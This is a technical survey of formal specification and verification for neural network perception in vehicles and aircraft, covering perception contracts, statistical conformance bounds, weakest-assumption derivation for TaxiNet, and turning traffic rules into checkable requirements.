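# Formal specification and verification of neural network perception components

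## What a perception component is and what can be checked about it

A perception component is a neural network, together with its pre- and post-processing, that turns camera images or other sensor data into an estimate that the rest of a system acts on. Lane-keeping assistants, self-driving cars and aircraft that taxi by camera all contain one. Formal specification means stating mathematically what such a component must do. Formal verification means proving that it does so, usually with a program that searches for the proof. Engineers routinely use both when designing computer chips, but applying them to perception is hard, largely because nobody knows how to express "there is a car ahead" as a condition on pixels.

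A car can use a camera behind its windscreen and a neural network to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as a cycle of four parts, known as a closed loop. The sensor records an image of the world in its true state, here a gap of 12 metres. The perception component computes an estimate of that state, perhaps 12.3 metres. A controller sets the brakes according to the estimate. The dynamics of the car (mass, tyres, road) determine how the braking changes the gap, and the camera takes the next picture. The controller has no access to the true gap, so a wrong estimate leads to wrong braking unless the design allows for the error.

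### The network as a function

A neural network is a chain of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function y = f(Ax + b). The layer computes weighted sums of the input numbers x using the weights in the matrix A, adds a constant from b to each sum, and applies an activation function f to the results. A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

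One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three ReLU units:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For the input (3, 2) the units yield 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. For (4, 9) they yield 0, 9 and 0, and the output is 9. The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, for every pair of numbers. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to less tidy values such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. The outputs are now 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all still close to the larger input. If a requirement allows an error of at most 0.1, the first two outputs pass, but the third fails because it is off by 0.21. A tester who tried only the first two inputs would have accepted the network, and a glance at the weights would not have revealed the failure.

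An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses windscreen camera images of 900 by 256 pixels in three channels, so each image is a list of 691,200 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. Its test problems range in size from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. An engineer can write a sensible condition on any ACAS Xu input because each one describes the state of the aircraft, whereas the brightness of a single pixel has no such meaning.

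### Why ordinary software verification stalls

According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a conventional verification program needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The program returns yes or no for whether the property holds, and a no usually comes with an example of the failure.

The system model is available, since the weights of the distance network are known exactly and Bollig shows how to rewrite any ReLU network as a formula of linear arithmetic. The formula gives each unit two cases, one where its sum is at most zero and it outputs zero, and one where its sum is positive and it outputs the sum. An algorithm can in principle settle every question in that language. In practice this takes a great deal of computation, because 300 units already allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 ×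 10⁹⁰. Better algorithms can reduce the computation but cannot supply the other two ingredients.

In an example driving rule from Mozumder and colleagues, the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. The output condition is easy to formalise as acceleration ≤ 0, but the input condition is hard, because a pixel formula for "in the same lane" would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, bends, reflections and every kind of light, for vehicles of any type and colour. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with pedestrians, and points out that anyone who could extract their number and position from an image without mistakes would already have solved the task. Bollig similarly remarks that with a formula for "dog" one would probably not need the network. *If a Human Can See It,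 So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers turned to machine learning because they lacked a specification. Writing requirements more diligently will therefore not close this gap. The toolkit paper *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

Quantifying over all possible pixel arrays does not help either, because nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record and that has no correct distance to estimate. A verifier would report huge numbers of failures that cannot occur on a road.

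The remaining option is to change what the requirement is about, and each way of doing so has a limitation. The requirement can cover images close to one for which a person already knows the right answer, but then verifying it shows nothing about images further away. It can relate the estimate to the true distance without mentioning pixels, which is the idea behind perception contracts. Mitra and colleagues point out that a verifier cannot prove such a contract from the network alone, because the true distance is not among the network's inputs. The requirement can also describe scenes by a few parameters from which a simulator generates images, but then the result holds only for the simulated images.

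The published discussion goes back to 2016, when Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They advised engineers to specify the whole system instead, for example by requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object. In 2018, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, sorted existing requirements into eleven classes. These include robustness against small input changes, input-output relations, monotonicity, fairness, coverage goals for testing and properties of the training algorithm. Mozumder and colleagues regard only the two very broad classes, robustness and input-output relations, as applicable to components that approximate a function, as the distance network does. The 2018 paper also proposed semantic robustness, which requires similar scenes, rather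 than similar pixel arrays, to lead to similar outputs, but it described the work on this as "very preliminary".

### The terms of a requirement

A contract states what a component may assume and what it must then guarantee. For example, if the lens is clean and it is daylight, the estimate must be within 1 metre of the true gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes sensor quality, delays and operating conditions among the assumptions. Operating conditions are the range of places, weather, lighting and traffic declared for the system, such as dry motorways by day.

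Within a single requirement the two halves are the precondition P and the postcondition Q. The requirement then has the form

for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

where x is an input and f the network. For the distance network, P might be "x shows a car 12 metres ahead" and Q "the estimate is below 15 metres". The formula imposes nothing on inputs outside P. A team can therefore make any requirement easier to meet by narrowing its precondition, and a reviewer should read that half first.

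Since "shows a car" has no formula, verifiers usually work with a precondition that does have one. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard form, which is that x lies within a distance ε of a reference image x₀. The set of all such x is a norm ball, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. The maximum-change norm, ℓ∞, takes the largest change in any single number. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 1/255, all the values may change at once, each by up to one step of the usual 256-level scale. The Euclidean norm, ℓ₂, takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the 691,200-number image, changing every value by 1/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 3.26. A radius has to be stated with its norm, because a Euclidean ball of radius 3.26 also contains images in which ten colour values change from 0 to 1 and the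 rest stay the same.

Even the small maximum-change ball contains too many images to enumerate. Each colour value can decrease by one step, stay the same or increase by one step, which allows up to 3⁶⁹¹²⁰⁰ different images, a number with about 330,000 digits.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, such as a frame that looks unchanged to a person but moves the estimate from 12.3 to 40 metres. A network is locally robust at x₀ if its answer stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, throughout the ball. A network that outputs 40 metres for the original frame and for every image around it is robust but wrong, so the correct answer at the centre has to come from elsewhere, normally from a human label or another sensor. Robustness also cannot be required everywhere. If any two pixel arrays within ε of each other had to receive the same yes-or-no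 answer, all arrays would have to receive the same answer, because a chain of such small steps connects any two images.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Suppose the property is that every image in the ball leads to an estimate below 15 metres. A sound verifier will not report "proved" if even one image leads to an estimate of 15 metres, and a complete verifier will report "proved", given enough time, if the property holds. A program could be sound but useless by always answering "unknown", or complete but dangerous by always answering "proved". The scoring in VNN-COMP 2026 reflects the greater harm of a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

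A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, such as an image inside the ball with an estimate of 15.4 metres. Anybody can easily check one by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that checking a proof takes a separate and more complicated program. When verifiers in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues therefore require the one that reports a violation to prove it with a valid counterexample.

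A generator produces images from a short list of numbers or a text description. An example is a simulator that draws a road from the settings "gap 12 metres, sun 30 degrees above the horizon, red car". Girard-Satabin and colleagues use one to write requirements that would otherwise have no formula. With s for the settings and g for the simulator, the requirement becomes

for all s: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

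and the property Φ can refer to the true gap because the gap is one of the settings. The settings also make it easy to build an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output on a test input is acceptable. For the scene above it could reject every estimate more than 1 metre away from 12.

### Four kinds of result

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals from testing, which offers no formal guarantee. Perception results can be divided into four kinds by the inputs they cover. The table applies each kind to the same camera frame, where the true gap is 12 metres, the estimate is 12.3 metres, and the postcondition requires the estimate to stay below 15 metres. These figures are illustrative.

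| Result | Inputs it covers | Claim about the example frame |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over a set | Every image in the set | Every image that differs from the frame by at most 1/255 in each colour value leads to an estimate below 15 metres. |
| Certificate with stated confidence | Every image in the set, with a small chance that the certificate is false | With 99.9% confidence, the answer to "nearer than 15 metres?" is yes for every image within Euclidean distance 0.5. |
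| Statistical estimate | Images drawn at random from a stated distribution | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of copies with random fog and brightness lead to an estimate of 15 metres or more. |
| Test that found no failure | The images tried | All 500 altered copies that the tester tried led to estimates below 15 metres. |

The 99.9% in the certificate means that the procedure, which draws random samples, has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing samples that lead it to issue a false certificate. People often misread it as meaning that one image in a thousand inside the ball may fail, but the certificate is either true of the whole ball or false. A team that issues a thousand such certificates should expect at most about one to be false. *BEAVER* (2025) accordingly lists verifiers with probabilistic guarantees as a separate class from complete verifiers and from those that are sound but incomplete.

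In the statistical estimate, by contrast, the 0.1% is a share of images. It comes from testing 3,000 random copies without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Failures may still exist. If one copy in a million failed, 3,000 draws would include no failures 99.7% of the time, yet a camera at 30 frames a second takes a million pictures in a little over nine hours. The figure also depends on the distribution of images, so a different mix of fog and sunlight gives a different rate. Hu and colleagues' requirements are also statistical. One is that recognition accuracy must not drop when artificial frost changes the images by no more than people can tolerate, a limit they estimated from experiments with about 2,000 participants. Individual images may fail as long as overall accuracy does not drop.

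The table does not rank its entries. The proof holds without exception for changes that a driver could not see, but it does not cover fog. The statistical estimate does, though it allows for exceptions. The choice between them for a safety argument depends on what can go wrong on the road. Zheng and colleagues stress that even a proved property of a network gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system.

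A test without failures supports a claim about other images only if the tester drew the test images at random from the same distribution. A directed search for adversarial examples does not sample at random, so a search that finds none cannot be used to estimate the percentage of images on which the component fails. Such a search is also weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist. For SoundnessBench, a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, the designers built counterexamples into some problems that standard search methods have difficulty finding. A verifier that reports "proved" on one of these problems is unsound, even if searches found no counterexample.

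## Deriving the required accuracy from the safety of the whole system

Even if an engineer cannot define what a car looks like in pixels, they can still work out how large the error in the estimated distance can be before the system becomes unsafe. This limit depends on the speed, the brakes and the controller, so engineers can often calculate it before the network exists.

### A braking example

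A car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle. Its brakes decelerate it at 6 m/s², and they respond 0.2 seconds after the camera takes a picture. The car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres during this delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 21.75 metres to stop. Once the estimated distance is 30 metres or less, the controller brakes fully until the car stops. The camera takes a picture every 0.1 seconds, and the car moves 1.5 metres between pictures.

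The last picture that can still prevent a collision comes at a true distance between 21.75 and 23.25 metres. One picture always falls in this interval, because the interval is as long as the step between pictures. If the car is not braking by then, the estimate from that picture has to be 30 metres or less. The estimate may exceed the true distance by 6.75 metres at 23.25 metres, and by 8.25 metres at 21.75 metres, so a limit of 6.75 metres is safe across the whole interval.

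Safety imposes no condition at other distances. Further away, an overestimate only postpones the decision to a later picture, and an underestimate makes the car brake early. Closer in, the car is already braking. The resulting requirement is much looser than demanding accuracy to within 1 metre at every distance, and it limits only overestimates. A component that always returned zero would meet it, but the car would never move. A team therefore needs a separate requirement against needless braking, for instance that the estimate must exceed 30 metres whenever the true distance exceeds 60.

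The tolerance is sensitive to the assumptions used to derive it. On a damp road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance is 25.5 metres and the permitted overestimate drops to 3 metres. At 4 m/s² the car needs about 31.1 metres and crashes even with perfect estimates, so no accuracy requirement can make this controller safe. If the software drops one frame on the dry road, the car moves 3 metres between estimates and the tolerance falls from 6.75 to 5.25 metres. The "assume" half of the contract should therefore specify speed, road surface and frame rate.

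### Perception contracts

A perception contract generalizes this reasoning. It is a map M from each true state x to the set M(x) of estimates the component may return in that state. In the braking example, M(x) contains the estimates up to 30 metres if the car is not yet braking and the true distance is between 21.75 and 23.25 metres. In every other state, M(x) contains all estimates.

The term comes from Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. A slightly later definition by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, also takes account of the environment e, which stands for influences such as light and fog. The component returns the estimate o(x, e). The controller and the dynamics together determine the next state from the current state and the estimate. The requirement R is the set of states in which the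 system has to remain. Given a set X of states, a set E of environments and a set X₀ of initial states within X, the map M is a perception contract if it has two properties:

1. Conformance: for every x in X and every e in E, the estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: a system that starts in X₀ and receives an arbitrary estimate from M(x) at each step never leaves R.

Correctness does not involve images, so engineers can prove it with established tools for control systems. Conformance concerns the camera and the network. Enlarging the sets M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder, so a useful contract needs sets for which both hold.

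Li and colleagues then prove that safety carries over to the real system. If M is a perception contract and X contains every state that the real system can reach from X₀ in the environments E, the real system never leaves R. The proof is by induction on time steps. The real system starts in a state that the system with arbitrary permitted estimates can also start in. At each step, by conformance, the real estimate is one of the permitted ones, so the next real state is also among the states that the correctness proof covers.

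Li and colleagues acknowledge that this looks circular, because one has to know where the system can go to prove that it stays within R. They answer that a very crude outer limit for X is enough. The limit still has to be right, but one can check it without observing the real system. The correctness proof already requires computing the states that the system can reach with permitted estimates. If all of them lie in X, the real system stays in X by induction. The first state is in X, so the first estimate conforms, so the second state is among the computed ones and hence also in X, and so on. Checking conformance on the whole of R is always sufficient.

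*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) builds this into its definition. R is an invariant set, a set that the system can always remain in with suitable control. Conformance must hold at every state in R, and every step from R with a permitted estimate must end in R. For the braking car, R consists of the states where the car is not braking and has at least 21.75 metres left, and those where it is braking and has enough room to stop.

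The circularity undermines the proof if a team checks conformance only in states that a well-behaved system visits. If a bad estimate pushes a drone a metre off its planned path, the next image comes from a place the team never sampled. The next step of the proof is then unsupported, because the team has no evidence of conformance there.

A badly chosen invariant can also rule out a safe system. Astorga and colleagues found this with a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. Their first invariant required the vehicle's deviation from the lane centre, in position and heading combined, never to grow. Close to the centre line, even a tiny perception error can put the vehicle's estimated position on the wrong side of the line and make it steer away. They therefore dropped the requirement for small deviations. They had divided positions and headings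 into 40 regions, and the number in which every training image led to a safe action rose from 22 to 30.

To find a contract for each region, Astorga and colleagues use a decision-tree learner to propose a formula relating true values to estimates. A solver then searches for a pair of true and estimated values that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant. Any such pair goes back to the learner as a negative example. With the relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, this produced a contract for each of the 40 regions.

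### Learning a contract from data

LearnContract, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, represents each set M(x) as a ball with a centre and a radius that both depend on the true state. Its inputs are the states X, the environments E, the component, a target conformance p, a margin ε and an error probability δ. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the sample size n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).
2. Draw n pairs of a state and an environment at random from a chosen distribution, and run the component on the image for each pair.
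3. Fit the centre by ordinary regression from the true state to the estimate. The centre then includes any systematic error, such as a habit of overestimating distances.
4. Compute how far each estimate lies from the centre.
5. Fit the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that a chosen share of the data points lie below. The share here is p + ε.

In step 5, the fitting procedure penalises points above the curve more than points below it. For a share of 91%, the penalty is 0.91 per metre above the curve and 0.09 per metre below it, so about 91% of the points end up below the fitted curve.

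The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random samples can lie from the true average. If p̂ is the share of n random samples that conform, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Setting the square root equal to ε and solving for n gives the formula in step 1. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples.

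The inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but LearnContract fits the centre and radius to the same samples it then counts. The measured share will therefore tend to be somewhat too high. A team can correct this by counting again on fresh samples.

Suppose a contract for the braking car is learned from samples taken in clear weather, where the component overestimates by 2 metres on average and 91% of its estimates lie within 3 metres of that average. At a true distance d, the learned set runs from d − 1 to d + 5. The largest estimate in the critical interval is 28.25 metres, so the car brakes in time and the contract is correct. If the samples include thick fog, the 3-metre radius might grow to 6 metres and the largest estimate to d + 8. A picture taken at 23 metres could then yield an estimate of 31 metres. The car would drive on, and the next picture,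 at 21.5 metres, would come too late.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues had earlier derived the radius from the safety requirement instead of the data. They also fit the centre by regression, but then used a solver to find the estimate nearest the centre that would break the invariant, and set the radius just below that distance. For the braking car in clear weather, the radius is nearly 4.75 metres. The resulting contract is correct by construction, so the only remaining step is to measure how many estimates conform to it.

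With LearnContract, the learned sets may turn out too large for safety. Li and colleagues deal with this in a second algorithm, DAREPC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts). It starts from a nominal environment in which the system works, and looks for a wider range of environments that is still safe:

1. Learn a contract over all candidate environments, and put the set of initial states in a queue.
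2. Take a set of initial states from the queue. Compute an outer bound on the states that the system can reach from it at each moment, given any estimates that the contract permits.
3. If at some moment the bound lies entirely outside R, stop and report these initial states and environments as a counterexample.
4. If the bound lies partly outside R, split the set of initial states in two and return both halves to the queue. Remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, always keeping the nominal one, and learn a new contract for the rest.
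5. If the bound never leaves R, accept this set of initial states.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then return the current contract and environments.

For the braking car, step 4 would discard the thickest fog first. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with either a contract or a genuine counterexample. The proof assumes that the component conforms, that the learned sets and the reachability bounds converge to the real behaviour as the environments shrink towards the nominal one, and that the real system meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

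The published pseudocode does not recheck initial states that it accepted under an earlier contract. The final result is valid for those states if the new sets M(x) lie inside the old ones. Li and colleagues observed this nesting in a landing experiment, comparing contracts after zero, three and six refinements, but refitting does not guarantee it.

DAREPC keeps the controller fixed and excludes some environments. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) change the controller instead. They simulate the system until it fails, learn a simple model of the perception errors from the failures, and design a new controller that tolerates those errors. They repeat these steps until they find no more failures. They tried the method on lane keeping and automatic braking.

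### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

In the first of their two studies, Li and colleagues simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to approach a runway. The reference path starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink along the approach, and it has to break off the landing if it leaves them. The environment has two parameters, the intensity of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun relative to the runway (−0.1 to 0.6 radians).

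In the second study, a small drone flies through a sequence of gates and must stay inside a tube-shaped region along its path. The environmental conditions are fog and ambient light. The images come from a neural radiance field, a model that learns from photographs to render the laboratory from any viewpoint. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses and keeps those that match the current image.

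| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Margin ε and error probability δ | 1% and 0.1% | 2% and 1% |
| Samples | 40,000 | at least 5,756 |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs in the accepted environments | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs that met the requirement, accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
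| Runs that met the requirement, excluded environments | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The accepted environments for the drone form a roughly round region centered on clear air and bright light, while those in the landing study form a less regular shape. DAREPC excluded many landing environments with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also excluded a patch where ambient light was almost nominal (0.95 to 1.1) and the sun angle was 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare there makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. But at the same sun angles it accepted ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. A team that tested one influence at a time would probably have missed both patches.

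The method excludes the environments in which it could not prove safety, and some of them are harmless, as the two successful landings show. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting positions, including heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, DAREPC split the initial states five times and reduced the environments eight times, then returned a counterexample. All 30 landings simulated from the reported states and environments violated the requirement.

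The drone study fits the theory less well because the definition treats an estimate as a function of the current state and environment, whereas a particle filter also uses earlier images. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the reference path so that the data would resemble a normal flight. This is reasonable for measuring typical accuracy, but it provides little data for states off the path, where the circularity in the proposition does matter.

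### From single frames to whole runs

The safety proof holds for runs in which every estimate conforms, but the landing data support a conformance rate of about 90% per frame. If frames conformed independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all 100 frames conformed in ten seconds of operation at ten frames a second would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

Real frames are not independent, since a low sun that dazzles the camera in one frame will usually dazzle it in the next. If 90% of frames conform on average, nine approaches in ten could conform throughout while the tenth fails in every frame, or every approach could contain some bad frames. The share of fully conforming approaches can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

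A much higher conformance rate would be enough however the errors cluster. If at most one frame in 100,000 fails on average, at least 99.9% of 100-frame runs conform throughout. Showing this with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.1% would take around 35 billion samples even if none failed, because the inequality is loose for rates close to 100%. An exact calculation for a test with no failures requires about 690,000 fresh random samples. That is feasible in a simulator, but the component would have to pass on every sample, and the components in these studies have far lower conformance rates.

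Li and colleagues point to their simulations, in which conformance was higher than in the training samples and every run in the accepted environments was safe. Across the 30 landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates broke the contract, an average of almost 14 per landing. One landing left the bounds predicted by the reachability computation, which Li and colleagues attribute to imperfect conformance, but it still met the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues suggest this can happen because images change smoothly as a vehicle moves, so the system as a whole may be more robust to occasional errors than a single-image analysis implies.

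The proof does not account for this tolerance, because it does not cover the rest of a run after an estimate violates the contract. The evidence for such runs comes from a small number of simulations. Thirty successes out of thirty are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and twenty out of twenty with a rate of up to 14%. Contract violations can also be harmful. Miao and colleagues used a contract at run time to correct the estimates of a simulated car-following system. This made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and all 12 that remained unsafe contained estimates that violated the contract.

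Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the conformance figure as the probability that the system is safe. The figure describes samples from a distribution that the tester chose, which may differ greatly from the situations the system meets in operation. Li and colleagues name the same problem, distribution shift, as a limitation of their method. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They measured a heading accuracy of 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, so a conformance figure from bright conditions would be useless for dark ones. Watson, Alur and colleagues also point out that a contract gives no measure of safety once the component violates it, which is one reason they calculate the probability of an error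 in the closed loop instead.

Because nobody can prove conformance from the network alone, Astorga and colleagues recommend testing it extensively and monitoring it in places where extra sensors provide ground truth.

Engineers can also design the system to tolerate an error in one picture. In the braking example, suppose the component must keep its overestimate within 5.25 metres at all true distances from 21.75 to 24.75 metres. The car now takes two pictures in this critical interval, and an estimate within the limit from either one is enough to stop the car. If each estimate violates the limit independently in 10% of cases, both do so in only 1%. If fog causes the errors, both estimates will probably violate the limit together, so the second picture adds little protection.

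### Computing the requirement without the network

The braking requirement followed from the car and its controller alone. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automate this kind of derivation. They compute the weakest assumption on perception, which is the least restrictive condition that still guarantees the system's safety. Any perception component that violates it can lead to a failure in the system model.

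The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception component, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. TaxiNet takes one camera image and estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle to the centre line in degrees). The aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

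The method requires a model with finitely many states. In the coarsest version, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the position into left, centre and right, with boundaries at 2.7 metres on either side, and the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.67 degrees. The controller has three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. They first confirm that the system is safe with perfect estimates, and then proceed as follows:

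1. Combine the models of the controller and the dynamics, allow every possible estimate at every step, and add an error state for each violation of the safety limits.
2. Work backwards from the error state. Any state that can lead to it before the next estimate arrives also counts as an error, because perception can no longer prevent the failure.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of observations can lead to. If one of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
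4. Permit all sequences that the controller and dynamics can never produce, since they do no harm.
5. Delete the error state and every step into it. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

These sequences contain both true states and estimates. For testing on single images, a further algorithm extracts a simple rule for which estimates are acceptable in each true state. For example, if an aircraft is right of the centre and points right, going straight or turning right would take it outside the limits, so the controller has to turn left. It does so for exactly three estimates: right of centre and pointing right, right of centre and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right. The rule therefore permits only these three of the nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is right of the centre but points straight ahead, only a right turn is dangerous, so six of the nine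 estimates are acceptable.

The rule is easier to satisfy than a demand for the correct answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images. The network recognised a position on the right in 60.2% of cases and otherwise reported the centre. It recognised a heading to the right in 51.6% of cases and reported straight in 37.7%. If position and heading errors are independent, as in their probabilistic model, then when the aircraft is on the right and points to the right, TaxiNet gives the correct pair of answers about 31% of the time and one of the three safe pairs about 74% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore overstate the danger considerably, but roughly a quarter of the estimates in this position still lead to a command that takes the aircraft outside the limits.

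The computation scales fairly well for a system this simple. With three position intervals, the controller and dynamics have 99 states, the assumption has 7, and the computation takes a fraction of a second. With 101 intervals, the controller and dynamics have 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated a version of the assumption that uses only estimates, so that it can serve as a monitor during operation, when the true state is unknown. This version is stricter because it has to be safe without that information. In their probabilistic analysis, the chance that TaxiNet violates it at some point approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

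The weakest assumption is the better choice before the network exists, or when a supplier needs a requirement that does not depend on a particular design. Deriving it requires no images, and it does not exclude any network that would be safe in the model. But it does not show whether a real network can meet it, or in what weather. It also depends on a finite model of the controller and dynamics, which can have too many states to handle when the system has many continuous variables, such as the drone with twelve.

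A learned contract suits a team that has a network and a simulator and wants to know the conditions in which the system may operate. LearnContract and DAREPC handle continuous motion and complicated perception software, and they can reveal problems such as the glare on the runway. Their results apply to one version of the network, so a team has to measure conformance again after every retraining. Retraining does not change the weakest assumption, but if the controller changes, the team has to recompute that assumption and, for a learned contract, repeat the proof of correctness.

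## Writing requirements on images in a checkable form

Braking distances and taxiway limits lead to numerical requirements, but traffic rules are usually sentences about a scene. Before a tool can check such a sentence, someone has to decide exactly which images it covers and which outputs it forbids. For example, a rule from Mozumder and colleagues forbids accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It applies to a network that turns a camera image directly into acceleration and steering commands.

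### From a traffic rule to a requirement

The rule comes from section 46.2-816 of the Virginia driving code, which forbids following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues interpret "too closely" using the common advice to stay two, three or four seconds behind. At 15 m/s, a two-second gap is 30 metres.

The requirement is deliberately weaker than the law. Its precondition P is narrower than the law's precondition P\*, because it covers only gaps up to 10 metres. Its postcondition Q is more lenient than the law's postcondition Q\*, because it forbids acceleration but does not demand braking. If P implies P\* and Q\* implies Q, any output outside Q on an image that meets P also violates the law. A car travelling at 15 m/s that accelerates 8 metres behind the next vehicle violates both the requirement and the law. A car that holds that speed 20 metres behind violates only the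 law, so a component that meets the requirement may still let the car break the law.

Both implications need checking. At any speed below 5 m/s, a car travels less than 10 metres in two seconds. In a queue moving off at 3 m/s with 8-metre gaps, a car may therefore lawfully accelerate, but doing so would violate the requirement. Adding "and the car is travelling faster than 5 m/s" to the precondition restores the implication for the two-second rule, though the speed must come from the speedometer because a single image does not show it.

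Another of Mozumder and colleagues' requirements had too broad a precondition. Under it, the car must decelerate whenever a red or yellow light controls its lane, and the component failed it very often. In the failing images they inspected, the red light was so far away that a driver would not brake yet. They suggest adding "within 25 metres" to the precondition. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car needs 21.75 metres to stop from 15 m/s but about 37 metres from 20 m/s, so the narrower requirement would allow the faster car to start braking too late. After a failure, a team should change a precondition only for a reason it could have given before the test.

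### Glossary terms

Mozumder and colleagues write every requirement in the form "If *precondition*, then the component shall *postcondition*". They build the precondition and the postcondition from a fixed glossary of terms, each either true or false. For example, "within 10 metres" means "within 4 metres, or between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10", because the labels use these ranges.

The three conditions in the example have to apply to the same vehicle:

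there is a vehicle v such that within10(v) and in_front(v) and same_lane(v)

Mozumder and colleagues attach the terms to individual objects rather than to the image as a whole. Otherwise, a car 5 metres away in the left lane and another 30 metres ahead in the same lane would together meet the precondition by mistake. They take the objects from a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them. From the entries "own car in lane 1", "lane 2 left of lane 1" and "car 17 in lane 2", a program can infer that car 17 is in the lane to the left. They applied this method to 10,885 images from a driving simulator. For portraits and animal photographs, they asked a visual question-answering model a yes-or-no question for each term.

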